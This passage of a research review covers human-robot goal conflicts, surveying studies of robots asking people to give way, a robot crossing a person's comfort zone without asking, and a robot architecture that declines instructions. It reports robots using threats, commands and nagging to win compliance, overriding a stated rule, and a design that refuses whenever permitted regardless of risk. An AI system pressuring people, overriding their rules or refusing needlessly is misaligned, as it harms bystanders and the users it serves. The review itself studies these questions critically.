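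These experiments used a simulated person instead of human participants, and few real cooks would accept 260 steps of instruction. The simulated person's behavior also depended partly on the method being tested. When a method valued the two partners' actions jointly, she chose her actions by that joint value, but with the other methods she ignored what the robot did. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a more helpful partner rather than a better robot.

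### Whose priorities are they?

In both games, the person knows the right answer. The scouts start by giving each goal 25% only because they don't know the commander's priorities, so nobody loses anything when they abandon those numbers. If they knew her percentages, they would have nothing left to disagree about, so by the rough test for a goal conflict, their differences are misunderstandings. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning rules out conflict by giving both players the same reward. Even the commander has little at stake, because the researchers gave her the priorities and she couldn't reconsider them if a scout found something surprising.

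Although the scouts have nothing to bargain for, the methods could still be useful in a real conflict of goals. Klein and colleagues held that a machine can negotiate only if it can convey its current goals, and the scouts' full explanations did that to some extent.

To change this, the scouts would need priorities from someone who has a right to set them and loses out if the scouts give them up. Suppose a mapping office owns the scouts and needs the terrain surveyed, while the commander needs the devices investigated. One route is worth 10 to her and 2 to the office, another 2 to her and 10 to the office, and a third 8 to each. Scouts that learn only her priorities will propose the first route, and they will be perfectly aligned by this study's measures. A second participant could play the office, with each player paid according to their own priorities, so that giving in would cost somebody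 money.

The scouts would then have to keep their own weights separate from their estimate of the commander's, and use a third set for any compromise. The commander would need two sets of sliders, one for the scouts' priorities and one for their estimate of hers, which are the same in the present game. She would also need a way to make a counter-offer, because a plain rejection could mean either that the scouts have misjudged her priorities or that they have understood them and she doesn't think the survey is worth doing.

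The researchers would have to compare negotiating scouts with scouts that always yield and scouts that always insist, and report what each side gains and loses. They should also ask the commander to predict the scouts' choices where the two sets of priorities favour different routes, which would show whether her trust is calibrated. They would need to check the explanations too, because the present program chooses their form by how satisfied the commander is. That does little harm while the scouts work only for her. If the scouts also worked for the mapping office, choosing by her satisfaction could favour explanations that leave out what she loses because of the survey.

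## Robots that ask people to give way

The commander and her scouts were on the same side, but a traveller loading suitcases into a station locker has no obligation to help a cleaning robot that needs the floor she is standing on. She didn't give the robot its job and may never see it again, so it has little chance to learn what matters to her. It can go round her, wait, or ask her to move.

### Firm and considerate at once

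Psychologists often describe how people handle such conflicts with the dual concern model. The model has two scales, one for how much a party cares about its own outcome (assertiveness) and one for how much it cares about the other party's (cooperativeness). Combinations of the two give five styles. A robot that wants to vacuum a kitchen where somebody is cooking could behave in any of them:

| Style | Concern for self | Concern for the other | What the robot does |
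|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | High | Low | Tells the cook to get out |
| Collaborating | High | High | Asks what she still has to do and looks for an order of work that suits both |
| Compromising | Medium | Medium | Vacuums half the floor and leaves the half she is standing on |
| Accommodating | Low | High | Drops the job for today |
| Avoiding | Low | Low | Parks in the hall and doesn't raise the matter |

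Because the scales are separate, a robot can pursue its own goal without giving less weight to the cook's. Babel and colleagues define assertiveness similarly, as standing up for one's interests in a confident, cooperative and unthreatening way. They regard accommodating and avoiding as ineffective because neither does much to advance the party's own goal. Current cleaning robots, which stop at an obstacle and wait, fall into these categories.

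An assertive request can be part of two kinds of negotiation. In an integrative one, the parties tell each other what they need and look for an outcome that works for both. In a distributive one, each tries to get as much as possible at the other's expense. A robot that tells a cook "I need this spot for five minutes" could be starting either kind, depending on what it does if the cook answers "give me two minutes first".

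### Fifteen ways to clear a floor

Babel and colleagues drew on research into human persuasion and negotiation to develop fifteen strategies for a robot, and tested them in two online experiments. In the first, 61 people, mostly students, imagined hurrying to stow luggage at a station while a cleaning robot needed to get past. In the second, 93 people imagined preparing food in their own kitchen 15 minutes before a party, when a robot started vacuuming where they stood.

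Participants watched short videos of three robots driving towards the camera. Both groups saw the Roomba, a small vacuum cleaner, and Pepper, a humanoid. The third robot was an industrial floor cleaner at the station and another humanoid, TIAGo, in the kitchen. Each participant then read descriptions of five strategies, said what they would do, and rated each strategy on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. The main strategies came out like this:

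| Strategy | What the robot does | Rating at the station | Rating in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Stops until the person moves | Good | Neutral |
| Appeal | Asks politely | Good | Good |
| Apology | Says sorry for the disturbance, then asks | Good | Neutral |
| Explanation | Gives a reason for needing the space | Neutral | Neutral |
| Showing a benefit | Points out that the person will have a clean station or kitchen | Neutral | Neutral |
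| Humour | Promises good weather, or to join the party later | Neutral | Good |
| Plea for sympathy | Calls itself a poor cleaner or a poor robot | Bad | Good |
| Edging closer | Starts, stops and starts again, up to a safe distance | Bad | Neutral |
| Command | Orders the person to move | Bad | Bad |
| Nagging | Makes the same demand three times | Bad | Very bad |
| Threat | Says it will call security, or go on strike | Very bad | Bad |
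| Physical contact | Touches the luggage, or stops 5 cm from the person's feet | Very bad | Bad |

The researchers expected people to dislike the pushy strategies but comply with them more. People did dislike them, but were less willing to comply. At the station, 86% said they would move for a robot that offered to thank them in front of bystanders, about as many as for an apology or ordinary thanks. Only 41% said they would move for a robot that got louder until people noticed, a typical result for the pushy strategies, and 11% said they would refuse outright.

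Compliance was lower at home. When the robot first asked the person to step aside and then to leave the kitchen, compliance was 46%, about average for the friendly strategies. It was 26% when the robot said "Thank you for leaving the kitchen", evidently because participants heard this as an order. About a third refused when the robot commanded or threatened them. Babel and colleagues interpret this as reactance, the anger or opposition people feel when a request seems to threaten their freedom to choose. Nine participants wrote that they would switch a pushy robot off. Threats and nagging frightened people most in the kitchen, as did physical contact at the station.

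Polite requests were effective in both places, though participants found no strategy more acceptable than waiting. Babel and colleagues recommend politely explaining the goal and showing the benefit, and suggest that a household robot start with an appeal and become more insistent only if that fails. They also recommend humour for stations, even though their own summary of the station results lists it among the strategies that were neither effective nor accepted.

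### Why people accept a request, and why they move

Participants accepted a strategy more if they found it polite and trusted the robot that used it. In the kitchen, they were also more willing to comply with strategies they accepted. At the station, acceptance and compliance were unrelated, so people would step aside even if they objected to the robot's manner. Babel and colleagues suggest this may be because people in public feel watched and in a weaker position. A station operator who looked only at how often people moved would miss these objections.

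Perceived power was the best predictor of compliance, but the relationship at the station was the opposite of that in the kitchen. When the robot used a pushy strategy at the station, each additional point of perceived power on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of a more compliant answer by about four. When it used a friendly strategy in the kitchen, each point divided those odds by about four. Babel and colleagues explain the reversal by ownership, arguing that a person at home expects to be in charge and resists a robot that seems to be taking over.

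That is plausible, but participants rated the robot's power after saying what they would do, and one of the questions asked who had asserted themselves. Someone who had just agreed to move would probably answer that the robot had asserted itself. This could explain the station result even if power had no effect, though it makes the kitchen result harder to understand.

The researchers also asked how people would react to the same behaviour from a human. At the station, participants found threats, appeals and apologies more acceptable from a human cleaner than from any robot. They tolerated being edged towards or having their luggage bumped most when the Roomba did it, presumably because it couldn't hurt them. At home, participants accepted jokes and pleas for sympathy only from a member of the household. But for most strategies the robots did about as well as an imagined domestic help, which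 suggests that social standing mattered more in the kitchen than looking human. Only about 20 people rated each strategy at the station and 32 in the kitchen, and with so many comparisons, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

### "When I've finished"

Participants chose from four answers: move at once, move, move after finishing their own task, or stay. The compliance percentages count only the first two. In the kitchen, the most popular answer was to move after finishing the task, which is a compromise or better in the dual concern model. If the cook needs five minutes and the party starts in fifteen, she can get her food ready and the robot can still clean the floor. Four other participants would have told the robot to vacuum around them.

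Those answers are counter-offers. A robot that could accept them would have resolved many of these conflicts immediately, but the robots in the experiments could only make requests. Some of the low compliance at home may therefore reflect good sense more than hostility to robots.

People who live with a robot will also hear its requests repeatedly. In *It Will Not Take Long!*, Babel, Hock and colleagues (2022) had 103 people go through six conflicts with a household robot over two online sessions. The robot made a polite appeal, gave a command, or played down the size of its request, and it either thanked people for complying or didn't. Playing down the request and then thanking people worked best, and only this combination led participants to say they would comply with the robot about as readily as with a member of their household. Participants also found the robot more trustworthy over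 time.

The result depends on the request really being small. If a robot promises to be quick and then occupies the kitchen for half an hour, it may get its way the first time, but its owner should trust the promise less the next time. To show that the increase in trust was calibrated, the researchers would have to compare what the robot promised with how long it took. They can't do this when people only imagine the conflict online, because there is no actual wait to measure.

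### A race for the lift

In the kitchen and station studies, participants brought their own ideas about how robots behave. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) first tried to change those ideas. Their 335 online participants imagined hurrying home to a high-rise building, carrying heavy shopping. In the scenario, a humanoid delivery robot arrives at the lift, which has room for only one of them.

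The experiment varied three things:

- **Expectation.** A short text announced either that the robot was programmed to behave submissively and give people priority, or that it was programmed to be dominant and would not always do so. The first group put the chance of the robot going first at 30% on average, the second at 75%.
- **Request.** The robot asked "Would you please let me go first?" or ordered "Let me go first!" In both cases it added that the food would get cold.
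- **Behaviour.** After the participant had chosen, a video showed the robot either entering the lift or waiting for the next one.

Anyone who let the robot go first had to wait 30 seconds. The researchers added this wait so that agreeing would have a downside, even online. They left out the combination in which people expected a dominant robot and got one that waited, which left six groups of 50 to 60 people each. Everyone went through the situation first without a request and then with one.

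| What people expected | Request | What the robot did | Would let it go first, no request | Would let it go first, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will go first | Appeal | Went first | 48% | 83% |
| It will wait | Appeal | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| It will wait | Appeal | Went first | 34% | 62% |
| It will go first | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |
| It will wait | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |
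| It will wait | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |

Compliance rose by 28 to 35 percentage points with an appeal and by 16 to 25 with a command. Some of this increase may not be due to the request itself, which always came with a reason and in the second round, after people had already faced the situation once. Hearing about the cold food might have persuaded some of them even without a request.

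Babel and colleagues compared a robot's appeal with a command in three pairs of groups, and the appeal got more compliance in all three. Averaged across the pairs, 71% of people would give way to an appeal and 57% to a command. With about 167 people on each side, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Because the difference wasn't significant in any single pair, the paper concluded that politeness makes a robot more acceptable but not more effective, which looks too strong given the combined results.

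On the other measures, people clearly responded better when the robot appealed politely, accepting and trusting it more and showing less reactance. They accepted and trusted it less if it then went into the lift first, and a polite request didn't make up for this when they had expected it to wait. Reactance increased even after an appeal among participants who had read that the robot would give way and then saw it do so, although it remained the lowest of any group. People who have been told that the robot will yield may be annoyed at having to answer a request at all.

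People who wanted the lift for themselves reacted very differently from those willing to wait. In the groups where the robot unexpectedly went first, it did so whatever the participant had chosen, even after an appeal that offered a choice. Of those who heard the appeal in these groups, participants who had refused scored 5.6 for reactance, and those who had agreed scored 2.4.

### What the expectation changed

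The highest figure in the table, 83%, is for people who expected an assertive robot and heard a polite request. Babel and colleagues conclude that people's expectations of a robot may matter more than how it asks. Participants chose before they saw how the robot behaved in the lift, so that behaviour can't directly explain their choices, though they had seen it behave the same way in the first round.

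Two explanations fit this result. People may have thought that this kind of robot had a better claim to the lift, or that it would go in regardless, so they might as well say yes. Participants had read only how the robot would behave, which favours the second explanation. The researchers could distinguish the two by telling some participants that the robot will wait but is carrying something urgent, and others that it will push in but is carrying nothing important.

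When asked what role they saw the robot in, 41% of participants called it a machine, 30% an assistant, 16% a tool and 12% a servant. Only two people chose "colleague" and three chose "friend". These answers did not differ significantly between the groups, so people who had read that the robot was dominant gave way more often without seeing it as an equal.

Participants also said what they would do if a human courier behaved in the same way. In three of the six groups, they were significantly more willing to give way to the courier than to the robot. In one of these groups, where participants had expected the robot to wait but it gave a command and went first, the figures were 76% for the courier and 56% for the robot. Participants would have let the courier go first about as often without any request. However, they had to imagine the courier because they saw no video of one, which may have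 made them more generous.

### At a real doorway

In *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, Thomas (2019) had 20 people meet a real robot at a real door. The robot was a wheeled machine with a box on top, 74 cm high, and could not speak. Each participant had to carry a form out of a small room while the robot came in, and then both had to return. Whoever started nearer the door had the right of way, so the participant had it on the way out and the robot on the way back.

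The robot used movement to negotiate with a person in its path. It first backed up 15 cm and paused, to show that it had detected the deadlock. It waited two seconds before advancing if it had the right of way, and eight seconds if it did not. If the person came forward, the robot moved back and turned aside. If the person stood still, the robot stopped 35 cm away, waited, and eventually retreated rather than force its way through.

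People nearly always took their own right of way without trouble, but they respected the robot's in only about half of the encounters. Over five rounds, six participants always let the robot through and five never did, with one or two exceptions when Thomas told them to. After he explained how the robot worked, four others gave way for the first time in the last round, while five who had given way until then stopped. Two of those five said they went ahead because of the explanation. Once people know that a robot will back down, some will make it do so. Similarly, some people who had insisted on their own way with the table-turning robot did so again in the hallway.

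When people respected the robot's right of way, they and the robot reached their destinations in 14.3 seconds on average, compared with 19.6 seconds when they didn't. But a person who pushes ahead usually gets through sooner, and the robot has to reverse. Thomas points out that the average measures how well the doorway works for everyone, which the person in it may not care about. Satisfaction didn't distinguish people who gave way from those who didn't, since someone who made the robot retreat every time could be as satisfied as someone who always let it pass.

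In one round, Thomas told participants that a person was steering the robot by remote control, but they were no more likely to let it through.

*Right of Way, Assertiveness and Social Recognition in Human-Robot Doorway Interaction* (Vaughan and Thomas, 2019) describes a second experiment, in which making the robot more communicative and assertive made people more likely to respect its right of way. Thomas also reports that the new behaviour polarised participants, and calls the reaction "Agency Alienation". In *I Get It Already!* (Knight, Lee and colleagues), a robotic chair tried to squeeze past people doing a puzzle at a standing desk, signalling only through its movements. People let it by in slightly less than half of the trials, similar to the result at the door.

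These figures are well below the 83% at the lift and the 86% at the station, but the gap doesn't prove that people overstate their willingness when they answer online, because the door robot and the chair made no spoken request and gave no reason. At the lift, 34% to 48% said they would give way to a silent robot, close to the figure at the door. To find out how far stated intentions can be trusted, researchers would have to put the same robot, saying the same words, at a real lift.

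### Should people expect to yield?

Babel and colleagues use the lift study to argue that it may be time to change people's expectations of robots, which designers have so far tried to meet. Robots increasingly do jobs that people used to do, with the same deadlines, yet people see them as inferior and put themselves first. A robot carrying urgent medicine can't do its job if everyone assumes it will wait. The researchers suggest that robots might have certain rights to priority, perhaps as proxies for people, and that a higher standing might also discourage people from kicking over delivery robots.

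The stronger argument is that the robot acts as a proxy for a person. Somebody has ordered the food or needs the medicine, and when the robot waits at a lift that person waits too, so refusing the robot can mean refusing a stranger who is out of sight. The doorway times also suggest that a shared rule would save people and robots time overall, as it does for drivers at a junction.

But this argument supports giving weight to the person a robot is working for, which people can do without seeing the robot as an equal. People make way for an ambulance because of the patient. In the lift study, compliance rose without any sign that people had given the robot a higher status. It would be enough for people to know what a robot is carrying and how it will behave, which is closer to the emergency blinkers that Klein and colleagues describe than to a change in social status.

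Such a signal works only if it is accurate. A delivery company gains whenever a bystander steps aside, and the bystander is the one inconvenienced, so the company has an incentive to make all its robots signal urgency. If they all do, people will start ignoring the signal, even when a robot is carrying medicine. Someone other than the company would need to decide which deliveries count as urgent.

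Babel and colleagues also object that an assertive robot could take the lift from an older person who can't stand for long. They think people should perhaps always be free to refuse without fearing consequences such as shame, and they ask whether people should simply accept a robot's inefficiency in some situations. Their concern about shame also counts against their earlier idea of drawing bystanders' attention to the person in the way, even though the friendly version got 86% compliance. A robot could ask for permission instead of priority, a kind of request relevant to *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2026). Alternatively, the robot and the person might find a trade that benefits both.

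These studies also measure success in a way that favours the robot. Babel and colleagues call a strategy effective if the person complies, so a robot that persuades a tired traveller to give up a lift she badly needs scores the same as one that persuades somebody with time to spare. The earlier paper does recommend, though, that a robot in a crowded place check whether a person can move before asking. Friedman, writing about robots stuck in crowds, likewise wants the robot to attract the right amount of attention at the right time. A better score would take what the robot's user gains and subtract what each person loses by moving. It would also give credit when a person agrees to move after finishing what they are doing.

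People who meet robots every day may care about more than how a request is worded. *But Where Are You Going?!*, by Fraune and Knepper, brings together five studies at a large warehouse where people work near mobile robots. The workers paid most attention to how the robots moved, including whether they moved consistently. A field trial with a cleaning or delivery robot could record who gives way, how long each side waits, and whether the same people still give way after a month. It should include a robot that only waits, because in the first two experiments by Babel and colleagues, people found no request more acceptable than waiting.

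## A robot that needs to enter someone's personal space

A robot that needs a lift or a patch of floor can usually wait until the person has left, but waiting doesn't help a robot that has to work beside the person, such as a care robot that needs to look at a bandage. When people first meet a robot, they tend to keep between 45 centimetres and 1.2 metres away from it, so a robot that has to come closer may be unwelcome even if it does its job well.

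Designers of such robots are often advised to give the person a say and to explain what the robot is doing. Robots that do one often do the other, so it is hard to tell which one people respond to. Welzel and colleagues tried to separate the two in an experiment they presented in November 2025.

### Four visits from Pepper

Twenty people each sat at a small table and worked on dot-to-dot puzzles. Red tape on the floor, about a metre from the chair, marked their "comfort zone", and the researchers told them that no robot should cross it. About seven seconds into each puzzle, Pepper, the humanoid from the kitchen and station studies, approached diagonally from the side. To "scan" the puzzle, it had to cross the tape and stop about half a metre from the person. This was a Wizard of Oz study, meaning that a person secretly operated the robot while it seemed to act by itself.

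Everyone met four versions of the robot, in one of four orders:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks first** | Asks "Can I proceed and cross the comfort line?" | Says it must come closer to collect information for its next task, then asks the same question |
| **Decides alone** | Crosses the line without giving a reason | Crosses the line, then says it had to do so to collect information for its next task |

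After each visit, participants rated six statements from 1 to 5. These covered whether they felt comfortable with the robot's behaviour, thought it would do harm, found it unpredictable, understood why it acted as it did, found its explanation helpful, and could trust it with their safety and comfort. The researchers reversed the scores for harm and unpredictability and averaged all six into one trust score. They interviewed everyone at the end.

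### What the figures mean

Who decided had a clear effect on trust, F(1,19) = 23.84, p < 0.001. F is the difference between the versions relative to how much people's reactions vary anyway, and it tends to be around 1 when there is no real effect. The 1 in brackets reflects the comparison between two kinds of robot, and the 19 is the number of participants, twenty, minus one. The p-value means that if it made no difference who decided, fewer than one in a thousand such experiments would produce a result this extreme.

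The paper gives no average scores, so the effect can't be stated in points on the scale. But an F of this size implies that the average gap between asking and not asking was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of that gap across participants. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about six people in seven would have trusted the asking robot more. (The paper also gives a standard measure of effect size, partial eta squared, as 0.239. The F value implies about 0.56, so the printed figure may be a related measure under the wrong name.)

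Explaining had no significant effect (F = 0.49, p = 0.491). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. There was also no clear sign that an explanation helped one kind of robot more than the other (interaction p = 0.19).

These two results are much less certain than the first, because an experiment with 20 people will often miss a small or moderate benefit. It would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if that difference were at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation. However, two of the six statements were about understanding the robot's reasons and finding its explanation helpful. Those should have given the explaining robot an easy advantage, yet its overall score didn't rise noticeably.

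Welzel and colleagues write that trust suffered especially when the robot decided alone and gave no explanation. But in their pairwise comparisons, the robot that crossed and then explained itself scored slightly lower than the one that crossed and gave no reason. That difference could easily be chance.

### Why asking helped

In the interviews, one participant compared the robot that asked permission to someone at the door who asks, "can I come in". Another said having a choice was a relief. Three said being asked mattered more while they were concentrating, because otherwise the robot could startle them.

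Some participants took the unannounced crossing as disrespect. One man said, "I was offended," and was reluctant to show the robot his drawing. Since the robot had come for information that he could withhold, offending him could also hinder its task. Others were mainly confused because they expected the robot to obey the rule about the tape. A few thought the robot's tone was ruder or its arm movements more threatening when it didn't ask, although the researchers had changed only a few words. Two participants who already knew Pepper felt no difference in trust.

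Some participants said they trusted the robot more once it had explained its goal. Others thought the situation was too simple to need an explanation, and one wanted much more detail, including what the robot would use the paper for. The robot said only that it needed information for its next task, which told the person its goal but gave her no reason to care whether the robot achieved it.

Explaining afterwards did little to help participants who objected to the robot entering their personal space. One man, who was offended, said an explanation might have reduced his discomfort, but he still wouldn't accept the behaviour. Another participant said the robot should explain before it enters someone's space or not at all.

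### More than one difference

The robot that decided alone differed from the asking robot in several ways. When it crossed the tape, it always broke a rule the researchers had just announced. One of the six ratings was about unpredictability and two were about comfort, so the experiment almost guaranteed part of the drop in trust. Babel and colleagues found that people at a lift also trusted a robot less if they expected it to wait and it went first. A comparison group that had not been told about the tape would show how much of the drop came from the broken rule.

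By asking "Can I proceed and cross the comfort line?", the robot also told the person what it was about to do, which one participant gave as a reason for feeling more comfortable. Even the asking robot that gave no reasons therefore provided some useful information, while neither robot that decided alone said anything until it had crossed the line.

The robot that decided alone also put its own task first every time, which is competing in terms of the dual concern model. A robot could also decide by itself to delay the scan until the puzzle is finished, but no participant met one that did. People may therefore object to robots that make decisions, or only to robots that always decide in their own favour.

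The paper doesn't report whether anyone refused the robot's request. If everybody said yes, Pepper ended up equally close in all four versions, and the difference in trust must come from how it got there. If some people refused, part of their higher trust may have come from being left alone. Participants also gave up very little by agreeing, and with the experimenter in the room, some may have said yes out of politeness.

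One remedy would be to run participants in pairs. The first person decides whether the robot may cross on each of, say, ten visits. The robot then crosses on the same visits with the second person, but never asks. Both get the same number of intrusions, so that number can't explain a difference in trust. The first person would still get the visits she chose while the second might not, so the researchers should also ask the second person afterwards which visits she would have allowed.

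A third group could meet a robot that decides alone but considers the person, crossing the tape only when the scan is urgent and otherwise waiting outside. This would separate the effect of the robot's autonomy from that of its selfishness. If people trusted this robot as much as the one that asks, selfishness would have been the main problem. If they trusted it clearly less, that would suggest they want to decide for themselves even when the robot is considerate.

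Another weakness is that Welzel and colleagues recruited whoever was available, and many of the participants were researchers, students or administrators. Since everyone met all four versions, a robot that didn't ask may have seemed rude partly because another version had asked a few minutes earlier. Varying the order spreads this effect evenly across the versions but doesn't remove it, and only five people met each version first. The researchers also found that older participants trusted the robot more, while women and taller people trusted it less. These patterns are unreliable with six background factors and only 20 people, and the researchers warn against generalising from them.

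The experiment provides good evidence that people trusted a robot less when it entered a space without asking, after they had been told it would stay out. Each version that asked first scored significantly higher on trust than each version that decided alone, even after correction for multiple comparisons. But the experiment can't support the broader claim that more automation lowers trust. It also found no effect from explanations, though this applies only to short ones like Pepper's.

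### Explaining before or after

Pepper explained itself before crossing when it asked permission, and after crossing when it decided alone. The overall test of explanation averages the two cases, so late explanations that did nothing or made matters worse could hide a benefit from early ones. The early explanations showed no sign of a benefit, but the person could also refuse the robot whatever its reason was. The study did not test a robot that stops at the tape, gives its reason, and then crosses without asking. One participant thought this could increase trust even though the robot would still cross.

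In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison with an automated car. Thirty-two people each took four drives in a simulator, during which the car slowed down, changed lanes or took another route for reasons they might not expect. The car gave no explanation on one drive, explained its action seven seconds beforehand on another, and explained it within a second afterward on a third. On the remaining drive, it gave its reason and then asked for permission.

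People gave the car higher trust ratings when it explained itself beforehand than when it said nothing (p = 0.013) or explained itself afterwards (p = 0.018). When Du and colleagues averaged the ratings for early and late explanations, the result was not significantly different from the ratings for no explanation (p = 0.482). Similar averaging could have hidden an effect in Pepper's case too.

The evidence for timing is somewhat confounded because each drive had its own set of events. An abruptly stopped truck, for example, appeared only on the drive with late explanations, and it may have lowered people's trust whatever the car said. Still, two studies of robots had similar results. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, found that people trusted a robot more when its system explained failures proactively, and rated those explanations as more understandable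 and timely. Zhu and Williams (2020) report that trust was positively associated with explanations a robot gives before it acts.

Asking for permission helped the car less than it helped Pepper. Drivers rated their trust lower when the car asked than when it only explained itself beforehand (p = 0.04), and they also thought it was less intelligent when it asked. When they ranked the four drives by trust, however, asking placed about as high as explaining beforehand, and both placed above the other two.

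One plausible reason for the difference is that the goals conflicted in only one of the experiments. The driver and the car both want to avoid the truck, so a car that asks whether to slow down gives the driver a problem it should be able to solve itself. Pepper needs to enter the person's own space, and even a very capable robot wouldn't be entitled to decide that for her. If this is right, having a say matters most when goals conflict, while early notice may be enough when they agree. Neither experiment tested this, since each involved only one kind of situation.

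A better test of timing would use a robot that decides alone and always pauses at the tape for the same few seconds, because even a silent pause gives some warning. The robot would give its reason during the pause, after crossing, or not at all. In a fourth condition, it would say only "I am going to cross the line now", to separate the effect of notice from the effect of a reason.

The reason a robot gives may matter less than designers hope. In *Effects of Referring to Robot vs. User Needs in Self-Explanations* (Stange and Kopp, 2021), a robot justified undesirable behaviour by citing either its own needs or the user's. Citing the user's needs generally didn't justify the behaviour any better or make the robot seem more trustworthy, though results varied between behaviours. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, a simulated robot that explained its moves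 in a competitive board game got no higher ratings for competence, likeability or safety than one that only announced them.

The benefits of an explanation may also take time to appear. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that at one point didn't come when called. Trust fell by about the same amount whether or not the robot gave a reason. By the end of the game, after the robot had returned to help, trust had recovered to 7.9 out of 10 among players who had heard a reason, compared with 6.2 among the others. Pepper's visits were short, and participants rated each one before the next began, so the ratings could have missed any slower benefit of its explanations.

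### When lower trust is the right answer

Welzel and colleagues measured how much people trusted the robot, but not whether that trust matched its behavior. The robot that decided alone crossed the line on both of its visits, so anyone who concluded that it couldn't be relied on to keep its distance was right. Its late explanation gave them no reason to change their minds, because "I had to" cross implies that it will cross again whenever it needs information. For these participants, an explanation that raised trust might have made their trust less accurate.

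High trust in the robot that asked permission was justified only if it would have respected a refusal. People who always said yes couldn't tell whether it would, because a robot that asked politely but ignored refusals would have looked the same to them.

A prediction test would work here too, as it would for the shopping robot and the scouts. Participants could predict whether each version of the robot would cross if, say, the scan was urgent or the person didn't reply. An early explanation might improve people's understanding even if, like the scouts' explanations, it left the trust score unchanged.

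## A robot that declines an instruction and says why

When a person gives a robot an instruction, the robot's program may find a reason not to follow it. A robot that declines out loud can state that reason, whereas two partners pulling on a tray can feel that they disagree without knowing why. To explain its refusal, the robot's program has to keep track of which consideration blocked the instruction.

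Most robots that could decline an instruction could give only two reasons, that they didn't know how to carry it out or that they weren't able to. In *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) wanted a robot that could also decline because of who was asking or what might happen if it obeyed. They added this ability to DIARC, a control architecture for robots that take spoken instructions.

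### Five conditions for saying yes

Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an instruction. The table illustrates them with invented examples about a kitchen robot that someone has told to mop.

| Condition | Question | What the robot might say if it fails | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do it? | "I don't know how to mop." | Teaching it |
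| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it? | "My water tank is empty." | Filling the tank |
| Goal priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | "I'm still bringing in the shopping." | Waiting, or cancelling the other job |
| Social role and obligation | Does my role oblige me to do it for you? | "Only people who live here can give me jobs." | Asking a resident |
| Permissibility | Would it break a rule? | "There's a baby on the floor." | Picking up the baby |

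Each reason for declining calls for a different remedy, so a bare "no" is much less useful than an explanation. The third and fourth conditions matter most for goal conflict because they concern the robot's other duties and whose wishes count.

The program doesn't go through the conditions in this order. It works in four steps:

1. It checks whether the person's words amount to an instruction. An indirect request such as "Could you deliver the package?" counts.
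2. It looks for a script or plan that would achieve the goal. If there is none, the robot says that it doesn't know how.
3. It works out whether to adopt the goal, given the speaker's role and the robot's rules. If not, it looks up the fact that got in the way and turns it into a reason.
4. It checks whether the adopted goal has failed. If so, the robot gives the recorded cause, or a general "Sorry, I cannot do that" if there is no record. Otherwise it says "Okay."

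The order in which a robot checks for reasons to refuse affects which reason the person hears. If somebody tells the robot to open a neighbour's letters and it has no script for opening letters, it will say that it doesn't know how, and the person may offer to teach it. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) argues that a robot may do better to give the moral reason, even when it has a more immediate one, so that it doesn't seem to condone the request.

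Briggs and Scheutz write the central rule of step 3 as

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and has no permission to leave it undone. Its obligations depend on the role of the person who wants the goal achieved. A supervisor can oblige it to pursue any goal except those reserved for administrators, while an administrator can oblige it to pursue any goal. Its permission to leave a goal undone comes from a safety rule, which lets it refrain from any action that could harm anyone, including itself.

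The safety rule allows the robot to refrain from the action but doesn't forbid it. However, the central rule makes the robot drop any goal it has permission to drop, so in practice it refuses whenever it is allowed to, regardless of the size of the risk or the value of the task.

Briggs and Scheutz say much less about priority and timing, the condition that the cook's robot would need most. The formula for a goal has a slot for its priority, but they give no rule for weighing a new instruction against a job the robot has already accepted.

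### At the edge of the table

In the demonstration, a person tells a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to sit down and stand up, and it does both. The robot is facing the edge of a table when the person tells it to walk forward. It says it cannot, because there is no support ahead. The person repeats the order, and the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot says "Okay", and it walks forward when the person gives the order a third time.

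| | Is there support ahead? | Is there an exception to the harm rule? | Could walking cause harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | Not known | No | Nothing suggests it | Adopts the goal, then stops when its sonar finds the edge |
| Second order | No | No | Yes | Doesn't adopt the goal |
| Third order, after the promise | No | Yes | No longer follows | Adopts the goal and walks |

The first two refusals have different causes. When the first order comes, the program has no belief about the edge, so it adopts the goal, and the walking script fails when it checks the sonar. The failure adds the belief that there is no support ahead. When the second order comes, the program can infer from that belief that walking might harm the robot, so it rejects the goal before trying to walk.

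After the promise, the edge is still there and the robot still believes it is. But the harm rule allows exceptions, and the promise presumably adds one. The program can then no longer infer that walking could cause harm, so it has no permission to refrain, only an obligation to its supervisor. Briggs and Scheutz don't explain how the program turns "I will catch you" into an exception, or why the sonar check doesn't stop the robot again.

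This is closer to a misunderstanding than a goal conflict, by the rough test for one. The person knows that somebody will catch the robot, but the robot lacks this information, and the two agree once it has it. It would be a goal conflict if the person wanted to see the robot fall. The program couldn't distinguish the two cases, because it assumes the promise is true.

The demonstration is a proof of concept that the researchers did not test on users, and they hand-wrote the code that picks an explanation for each type of case. They also showed the robot declining to walk into an obstacle and to follow an order from someone without the right role.

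### How strongly to object

A robot can put people off by the way it disagrees, even when it has a good reason. Takayama, Groom and Nass (2009), in *I'm sorry, Dave*, had 40 people work with a robot to choose the items that would best help them survive in a desert. The robot either always agreed with them or sometimes disagreed, and its voice came either from its body or from a separate box. People changed their answers more often when the robot disagreed, but they felt more similar to one that always agreed. They liked the disagreeing robot better when its voice came from the box, and the agreeing robot better when its voice came from its body. With about ten people in each group, these results are suggestive at best, and the robot offered opinions rather than refusing instructions.

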